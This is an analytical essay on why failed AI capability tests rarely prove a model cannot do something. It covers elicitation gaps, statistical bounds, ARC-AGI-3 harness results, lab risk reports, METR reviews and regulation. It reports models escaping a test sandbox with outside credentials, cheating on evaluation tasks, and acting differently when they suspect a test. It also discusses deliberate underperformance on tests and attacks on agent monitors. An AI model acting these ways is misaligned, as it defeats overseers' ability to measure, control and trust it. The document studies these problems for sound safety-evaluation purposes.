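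Clymer and colleagues think the argument can be very strong for weak systems, but they expect it to stop working as systems improve. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also support and copy itself on the internet.

### Where Barnett and Thiergart disagree

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound. If a system fails a task, someone might still get it to succeed with more training, better software or a new way of interacting with it, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have already drawn out the most it can do.

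CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a kind of flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a developer who had used the 5% result to argue that it lacked this capability would have been badly wrong.

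Both papers accept that a red team will miss some plans and that harnesses will improve. They differ on four of the six premises:

| Premise | Clymer and colleagues | Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the proxy tasks rules out the harmful plans | Testers can design tasks to make this true | The tasks may be too narrow to stand in for real situations |
| Fine-tuning brings out the ability | Needs research, but a large safety margin can allow for misses | Testers have no principled way to check |
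| The system stays incapable while in use | Monitoring, forecasts and a margin can support this | Dangerous abilities may arrive without warning signs |
| The red team keeps up with its opponents | Developers can argue for this, depending on who the opponents are | Possible in principle against people, but not against the system itself |

The last row depends on what kind of harm the developer wants to rule out. To rule out misuse, testers only have to find what human attackers could find, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, though they doubt that current tests are thorough enough. This approach also requires the developer to keep the weights secret, because an attacker who has them can fine-tune the model. A system acting on its own, however, may use abilities that no human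 tester has found.

Clymer and colleagues suggest dealing with that second worry by testing how well the system can plan. But the system might also fail a planning test for lack of a good harness, so the same problem seems to arise there. Fine-tuning doesn't fully solve it either because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, people can't demonstrate how to find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

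Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests can't set upper bounds is too strong for systems that are very far from dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that struggled to write a coherent page. It is hard to believe that a clever harness would let it plan and carry out a cyberattack. The evidence is partly its test results and partly what else people know about models of that size, which fits Barnett and Thiergart's more careful statement that a failed test isn't strong evidence *on its own*. Their objection is much more serious for a system that solves some of the harder proxy tasks and fails others.

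### No successes in 300 tries

Even with perfect elicitation, meaning that the testers have drawn out the most the system can do, a run of failures doesn't show that its success rate is zero. If the rate is $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

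The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 300 failures, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. Hoeffding's bound would be about 7%, which is much looser because it doesn't use the fact that every score was zero.

Even if testing bounds the success rate at 1%, attackers may still succeed, because they can try far more often than testers. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tries is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. If people then made 10,000 tries between them, the chance of at least one success would be over 99.99%.

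The number of failures needed depends on how many tries attackers will get. If the model has failed all $n$ test attempts, the chance of any success in $m$ tries is at most about $3m/n$, so keeping it below 5% takes about $60m$ failures. To cover 10,000 tries, testers would need about 600,000. This is rarely practical, except for tasks that a computer can run and grade in seconds.

Published tests often have far fewer attempts. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine. Each model seems to have had ten scored attempts at each task, so the upper bound on any one model's success rate is about 26%. Pooling all nine gives 90 failures and an upper bound of about 3% on their average success rate, but one model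 could be much better than the rest.

Here too, repeated attempts at one task add little evidence. If the 300 tries are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the bound for a new task may be closer to 10% than 1%. All these bounds apply only to the model under the testers' conditions. If a harness makes success impossible, testers could record a million failures with it and learn nothing about what the model can do with a different harness.

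### What a failed test does to a prior

How much a failure should change someone's mind depends on how often the test would have revealed the ability if it were there. Call this the detection rate, $d$, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. If a model without the ability never passes, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

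If 300 of 1,000 models have the ability ($\pi$ is 30%), a test with a detection rate of 90% catches 270 of them. The other 30 fail along with the 700 that lack the ability, so 30 of the 730 models that fail, or about 4%, actually have it. If the test catches only half of the 300, 150 of the 850 models that fail have the ability, or about 18%.

| Detection rate | Chance that a model that failed has the ability |
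|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 26% | 24% |
| 0% | 30% |

The 26% row is for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A test of 300 tries would produce at least one success only 26% of the time, so if there are none, the estimated probability that the model has the ability should fall only from 30% to 24%.

A second test helps only if it can detect capabilities that the first one missed. If each test has a 50% detection rate and their misses are independent, failure on both lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to about 10%. If both tests use the same harness and the harness causes the failure, the probability stays at 18%, where it was after the first test.

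People can argue about the 30%, but they can at least base it on what similar models could do. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because when a model fails, the testers usually don't learn whether a better attempt would have succeeded. They find out only if someone later gets the same model to pass.

### The same model at 63% and 99%

This happened several times in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. When the games came out in March, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private set, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. These scores are weaker evidence of inability than they look, because the scoring squares the efficiency ratio. A model could finish the first level of every five-level game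 with four times the baseline number of actions and still score only 0.4%.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing memory, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on the semi-private games. (Those are at different settings for reasoning effort. With both at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.)

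Other models had similar gaps. All scores in the table are percentages. The Standard column includes scores from before the foundation offered an adapter.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
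| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Most of the late scores come from Faisal. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, because the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon figures there are adapter scores.

Each row is a different model, so much of the rise in the Standard column from 0.5% to 81.2% is presumably due to better models. We therefore can't conclude that Opus 4.6 had the ability in March without showing it, though it may have had some of it, since it played one public game almost perfectly with the Duke harness. The differences across each row are clearer evidence about elicitation because they compare the same model with itself.

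These results also allow a rough estimate of a detection rate. A tester might want to rule out the ability to score 90%. The last four models in the table all have this ability, since each scored above 97% with an adapter. A tester using only the Standard harness would have found it in none of them. With a more cautious threshold of 60%, the tester would have caught three of the four and missed Gemini 4 Argon. Four models are far too few for a precise estimate, but a detection rate of 90% clearly can't be assumed.

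The gap seems to have a fairly mundane cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly with the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so while learning a game the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of dropping it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

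Both of those figures are for the 25 public games. The 7.8% in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol's official score, from the semi-private games. The Decoder compares 38.3% with 7.8%, which makes the two settings appear to have raised the score almost fivefold, but on the public games they raised it by a factor of 2.9. For the same reason, 38.3% on the public games doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten Opus 5, whose 30.2% is an official score. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the paper that introduced the games describes the public ones as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder.

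The Standard harness suits a test of general competence because it keeps out help that somebody designed for these games. Certifying inability calls for a separate score, measured with every kind of help that an attacker could find, because an attacker has no reason to accept the same limits.

### Gains from fine-tuning, tools and computing budget

Fine-tuning can reveal a lot that prompting misses, at least in small models. Vattikonda and colleagues' web agent completed 4.2% of the held-out office tasks before training and 28.8% afterwards. A tester who had only prompted the untrained agent might have concluded that it was incapable of office work. Training can also teach a new ability rather than reveal an existing one, but this distinction hardly matters for a safety argument if an attacker could do the same training cheaply.

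Outside testers usually can't fine-tune the largest models, because companies keep the weights private, but they can ask for other kinds of access. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to help METR set up its own harness. A model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it, so testing a version that rarely refuses should raise the detection rate.

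In METR's evaluation, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness, and the results depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. For example, 100 attempts might include 20 honest successes, 50 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating. The success rate would then be 20% if cheating counted as failure, 50% if it counted as success, and 29% if those attempts were left out. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the cautious choice when arguing that a model lacks a capability is not to count it as a failure.

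Better **tools** can turn partial success into reliable success. Laurente-Ticong also reports a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with new software that let it change speeds and send several commands at once. The limit on calls to the model was the same in both conditions. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average model cost fell from $164 to under $13. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but if the software made no difference, a gap this large in favor of the new version would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

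The robots and tasks differed from those in the laundry test, so the result doesn't show that better software would let the models do the laundry. But it does mean that testers should try other control software before treating the laundry result as a limit of the models.

The effect of a larger **computing budget** can depend on the harness. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. A tester who had only the Standard harness would have seen steady gains from more reasoning and might have expected still more to help, even though the model mostly needed its memory.

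The Standard run also cost less with more reasoning, about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer actions at maximum effort. All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so the foundation evidently made an exception. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. This barely affects an efficiency score, since such a slow solution would earn only about 4% for the level. But it could matter a great deal when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that needs six times as many actions as a human could still complete a dangerous task.

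### Failure at a step that every harmful plan needs

A developer who wants to claim that a system lacks dangerous capabilities in general can't test for all of them, so the claim has to rest on a shortcut. The most logical one is to find an ability that every harmful plan requires and show that the system lacks it. For example, if no one can steal a company's model weights without getting past a login, a system that can't get past logins can't steal them. If the system has at most a 1% chance of completing the necessary step, it has at most a 1% chance of completing any plan that requires that step, however many such plans there are.

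Failure on a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if every way of exercising that capability requires the proxy skill, and this assumption can be wrong. In the humanoid robot test, the models were bad at grasping objects, but some still got boxes onto shelves. In every successful attempt, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A tester who had used finger grasping as the proxy task would have wrongly concluded that none of the models could put a box on a shelf.

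People can also do the missing step for the system. A system that can't open an online account may be unable to support itself, but it can still help a criminal who opens the account for it. A developer therefore needs separate proxy tasks for harm a system could do alone and harm it could do with human help. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system might pick up a missing skill from instructions or examples while it works. Failure on a proxy task is most convincing as evidence that a capability is absent when the step it tests is hard to replace, people can't easily do it for the system, and the system is far from being able to do it.

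### A broad index below a threshold

Another shortcut is to give the system many varied tasks, combine the scores into an index, and argue that a system scoring below some threshold isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Evaluators then don't have to list the harmful plans, but the argument works only if the dangerous ability rises and falls with the index. There is some support for this in the general factor in model scores, which is the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others.

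The chance that a system with a low index has a dangerous level of an ability depends on how closely the two are correlated. Suppose both have bell-shaped distributions, the system's index is one standard deviation below average, and the ability becomes dangerous at half a standard deviation above average. The chance that the system is already dangerous is about 1.5% if the correlation is 0.8, and about 8.5% if it is 0.6. An index can therefore predict most abilities quite well and still leave too much risk for a catastrophic one.

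An index can also miss a system with unusual strengths. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people would miss. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks, yet the model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Clymer and colleagues had listed Chollet's work on general reasoning among existing tests for dangerous capabilities. A regulator using a 10% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have classed this model as too weak to worry about.

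Averaging several tests into an index helps only if readers also look at the individual scores. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small had scores of 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the three versions of ARC. Its average, 60%, is not close to any of the three. An index is therefore probably better for deciding which systems need closer testing than as the sole basis for clearing one.

### Weaker than a model already shown safe

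A developer can also compare the new system with an old one. If millions of people have used the old system without a disaster, and the new system is no more capable, the new system should be safe too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as common in AI safety cases because there is often no agreed standard for what counts as safe.

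They also point out that the baseline system may never have been formally certified. A year without a disaster is also a run of failures to cause one. The model may have been incapable of it, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody determined enough may have tried. If the old model was available only through a monitored service, its record is weak evidence that releasing the weights of an equally capable new model would be safe.

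Comparing a model with a safe baseline doesn't necessarily avoid the elicitation problem, because a weak harness may hold back one model more than the other. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Argon scored 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness, but the two were level with adapters, at 97.5% and 97.7%. If Fable 5.2 had been the safe baseline, a developer using only the Standard scores would have concluded that Argon was much weaker.

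The new system also has to be weaker in every relevant capability, not just on average, since a model that is worse in most areas but better at breaking into networks is not safer. Developers should keep comparing new models with the original baseline. If each release may be two points stronger than the last because that difference is within the margin of error, the tenth release could be twenty points stronger than the model people had reason to trust.

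### Checking that the test could have detected the ability

Medical laboratories run a *positive control*, a sample known to contain the virus they are testing for, alongside a patient's sample. If the test misses the virus in the control, the laboratory throws out the patient's negative result as well. AI testers can similarly run a stronger model through the same harness to show that the tasks are solvable, or check that the model they are testing passes easier tasks it is known to be able to do. These checks catch broken tasks and harnesses, but they don't show that the testers would find an ability that is hard to bring out.

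To directly estimate how often they would detect a hidden ability, evaluators need models that have one. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough.

If the testers recover 18 of 20 hidden abilities, their estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. With a 30% prior, the chance that a model that fails has the ability is then between 0.5% and 12%. By the $3/n$ bound, the testers would have to recover all of about 30 hidden abilities to be 95% confident that their detection rate is at least 90%. The estimate also assumes that the abilities testers miss in practice are no harder to find than those hidden by researchers. Abilities hidden by researchers may be easier to find,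 since the researchers know what to look for.

A **safety margin** allows for capabilities the testers miss. Clymer and colleagues suggest arranging tasks from easy to hard, up to the dangerous act itself, and measuring how far up the system gets. A system that can exploit a known flaw with step-by-step guidance is several steps away from attacking a defended network alone. The margin should be larger than any improvement likely to come from a better harness or a small amount of fine-tuning. Task difficulty is a better measure of the margin than percentage points on one test, since a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% without any change to the model.

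Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such a ladder gives reliable warning. If the middle and top steps both depend on the same improvement, such as better memory, the system may master them at the same time. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make this worry reasonable, though they show the effect across different models. The margin is more trustworthy when the remaining steps require clearly different things, such as technical knowledge, long-term planning and access to equipment.

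An inability argument should also have an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues define safety cases for a fixed deployment window, after which the developer must make the case again, as nuclear operators do when they renew a license. The right length depends on the claim. A claim that no current model can play ARC-AGI-3 well would have been true in March 2026 and false by September. A claim about one fixed model should last longer, because only the harness, tools and fine-tuning methods can improve. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled between METR's evaluation in late June and OpenAI's announcement on July 29.

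An expiry date alone is therefore not enough. A much better harness, a cheaper fine-tuning method, an update to the model, or a theft of its weights should end the certificate early. Lee and colleagues note that companies often build products on another company's model, which may change without notice, so the certificate should name the exact version. An expiry date is also useful only if the developer can withdraw the model when it passes. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep using the model with harnesses that people invent later, so the margin has to be wide enough to cover all of them.

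## How are held-out tests used in safety decisions?

Anthropic released at least five large models between June and November 2026. Before each release, its staff had to judge whether the model could take over the work of AI researchers or help someone make a biological weapon. Like other leading companies, Anthropic makes these decisions with *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of dangerous abilities. The company says in advance that a model with one of these abilities will need stronger safeguards. Staff use tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and this became much harder during 2026.

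### From test to decision in biology

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known kind of weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could help an expert team make a new kind that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that they met CB-1 but, "with some uncertainty", not CB-2.

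Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Fable and Mythos models lists the Virology Capabilities Test as a CB-1 evaluation. The test has 322 questions about problems that come up in virus laboratories, and its makers keep them unpublished. When it came out in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. A high score doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through the physical work, but Anthropic only needs grounds for caution here. If leaked questions had inflated the score, the worst outcome would be safeguards that the model didn't need.

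Nobody can write a similar exam for CB-2, because the answer key would contain designs for new weapons. Anthropic instead ran a trial with teams of experts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, that none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the new models hadn't reached CB-2 either.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't state what score would have triggered the threshold. If the next model's best report scores 5, staff who want to release it can decide that 5 is also too low to trigger the threshold, and no outsider could show that they had changed the cutoff. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons trial secret, but it could give the cutoff to an outside evaluator before the trial starts.

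The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on pass/fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time, so that outsiders mostly have to trust the company. An overall assessment can account for things that a single score leaves out, but it makes it harder to say that the company got a decision wrong.

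Because of the CB-1 decision, filters on Fable, the widely available version, block most biology research tasks, and organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Once a model has the dangerous knowledge, safety depends on filters like these, which can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it took eleven months to notice.

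### AI research tasks that models now pass

To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic used to rely on short engineering tasks that it could compare with human work. In one, the model had to speed up the code that trains a small language model, and staff counted a fourfold speed-up as four to eight hours of work by a skilled person. A model that couldn't do this was clearly not close to replacing a researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, sped the code up more than thirtyfold, and Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests could no longer rule out the capability.

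The result also didn't show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. Speeding up a given piece of code is a small part of the job, so success is only weak evidence that a model can do the rest, even though failure was good evidence that it couldn't do the job.

Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report and considered the survey weak evidence, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Much of the other evidence was private, including Anthropic's internal test suites. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

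Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of the model and partly on the absence of public reports, since the model's release, that it had automated a key area of research. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

In July, Anthropic placed Opus 5 below the threshold because it was "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers and engineers. By August, models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company still rates this risk "low" but is noticeably less confident in that rating.

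### Private tasks outside the company

METR's best-known test, which measures a model's *time horizon*, has the same problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates how long each task takes a person, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR also publishes a much shorter horizon for 80% success. In January 2026, it increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

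A month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model passed most of the tasks. Anyone who wants to rule out an ability has to use the top of the interval, which is about two and a half weeks of full-time work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

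Some of METR's tasks aren't really held out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which METR draws on, have public solutions, so models have probably trained on them. This could make a model's measured time horizon too long. That is a serious flaw in a measure of progress, but it is more tolerable when the aim is to rule out an ability, because the error overstates what the model can do.

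Anthropic uses a large hacking test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 security flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With so many items, a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. But all of these flaws were already public, so the scores may reflect some memory as well as skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, from about 7% to 65%, but one success is enough to show that a model can do the task. The network had no defenders,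 though, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended one.

The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office network that came first, so the failure wasn't evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed this simulation as well. In biology, the institute reported in December 2025 that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, so troubleshooting questions can now do little to rule out dangerous capabilities either.

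The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has used unpublished tasks mainly to compare models. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models. The tests included ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles and CAISI's own software test. The gap had looked much smaller in DeepSeek's published scores. Held-out tasks suit this kind of comparison because the main worry is that a developer's own figures are too high.

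Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a model from guessing that it is being tested. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so the lower rate could reflect better behavior overall or only better behavior when it suspects a test. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could similarly hold back.

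Testing can also be dangerous. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. That seems sensible, but a model may fail tasks without internet access that it could do with it, so a safer test may be worse at ruling out a capability.

### METR's review of the August risk report

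In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim with an eight-part argument. The first part is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without being caught. Most of the other parts concern how misaligned the models might be and whether the company's monitoring would limit the damage.

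In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

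METR's agreement therefore depends largely on the argument that the models are unable to cause the harm in question, just as the tests that could show the models' limits have become less informative.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide how much access METR gets. Even an evaluator that keeps its tasks secret may be unable to run them properly if the company won't provide the right version of the model.

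Outside evaluators have also begun to test the safeguards. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor each company's own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. These results are easy to interpret because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

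Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing auditing and verification before the science can support them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but this provides little assurance if nobody knows which tests would reveal the danger.

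### A threshold met on expectation

On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the August report. METR had much more access to internal data this time. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

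*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings of a companion report that measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Since October 2025, the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that overall progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was helping with the research, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

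This approach partly avoids the problem of saturated tasks because it measures how quickly scores are rising instead of whether a model passes a particular test. But METR acknowledged a weakness. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Those are also the easiest tasks for a company to generate in bulk and train on, so some of the rise could come from practice with similar tasks. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

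Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up too.

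Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

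Acting on a forecast makes sense for a capability like this one. A company that waits until it has measured a dramatic speed-up may have little time left to prepare, while a mistaken forecast mostly leads to unnecessary precautions. But a forecast can't replace the tests for long. Anthropic will eventually have to decide whether a particular model is safe to use for its own research, and to do that it needs to know what the model can do now.

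### What laws and contracts ask for

The **EU code of practice** for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and to leave a safety margin. They also have to try to draw out as much of the model's ability as realistic attackers could. So companies mostly need evidence that a model lacks certain capabilities, and their attempts to elicit those capabilities are part of that evidence.

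Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception is reasonable for small updates, though a poor harness could make the new model look safer than it is.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). If the auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own published safety framework, they won't need any held-out tasks. For example, they could find that Anthropic had fully followed its policy on CB-2 without learning what score would have triggered it.

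Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the **White House accord**, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check. It is too early to say whether they will run their own tests.

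The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It hasn't become law. A prosecutor would have to show that a system has one of these traits, and a single convincing demonstration might be enough. A developer who wanted to be sure of complying would have to show that its system had none of them, which is much harder for the reasons that apply to any claim that a system can't do something.

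In October 2025, **Microsoft and OpenAI** agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The verdict would have affected Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research. The companies didn't announce what test the panel would use. They revised the deal in April 2026, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

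| Rule or contract | What someone has to prove | Who holds the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | Absence | Anthropic |
| EU code of practice | Absence, with a safety margin | The company and outside evaluators |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably that the company followed its framework | Probably the company, with auditors checking its work |
| White House accord | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
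| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Presence for a prosecutor, absence for a cautious developer | Not yet settled |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2025 terms | Presence | An independent panel |

What someone has to prove also determines whether a company would be tempted to raise or lower its score. Under the 2025 contract, OpenAI could have gained from a high score, so a panel would have wanted tasks that OpenAI had never seen. Under a ban on precursor traits, a developer gains from a low score, which it can get by testing with a poor harness or by training the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test. To prevent that, the testers would need to choose the harness themselves and have permission to fine-tune the model.
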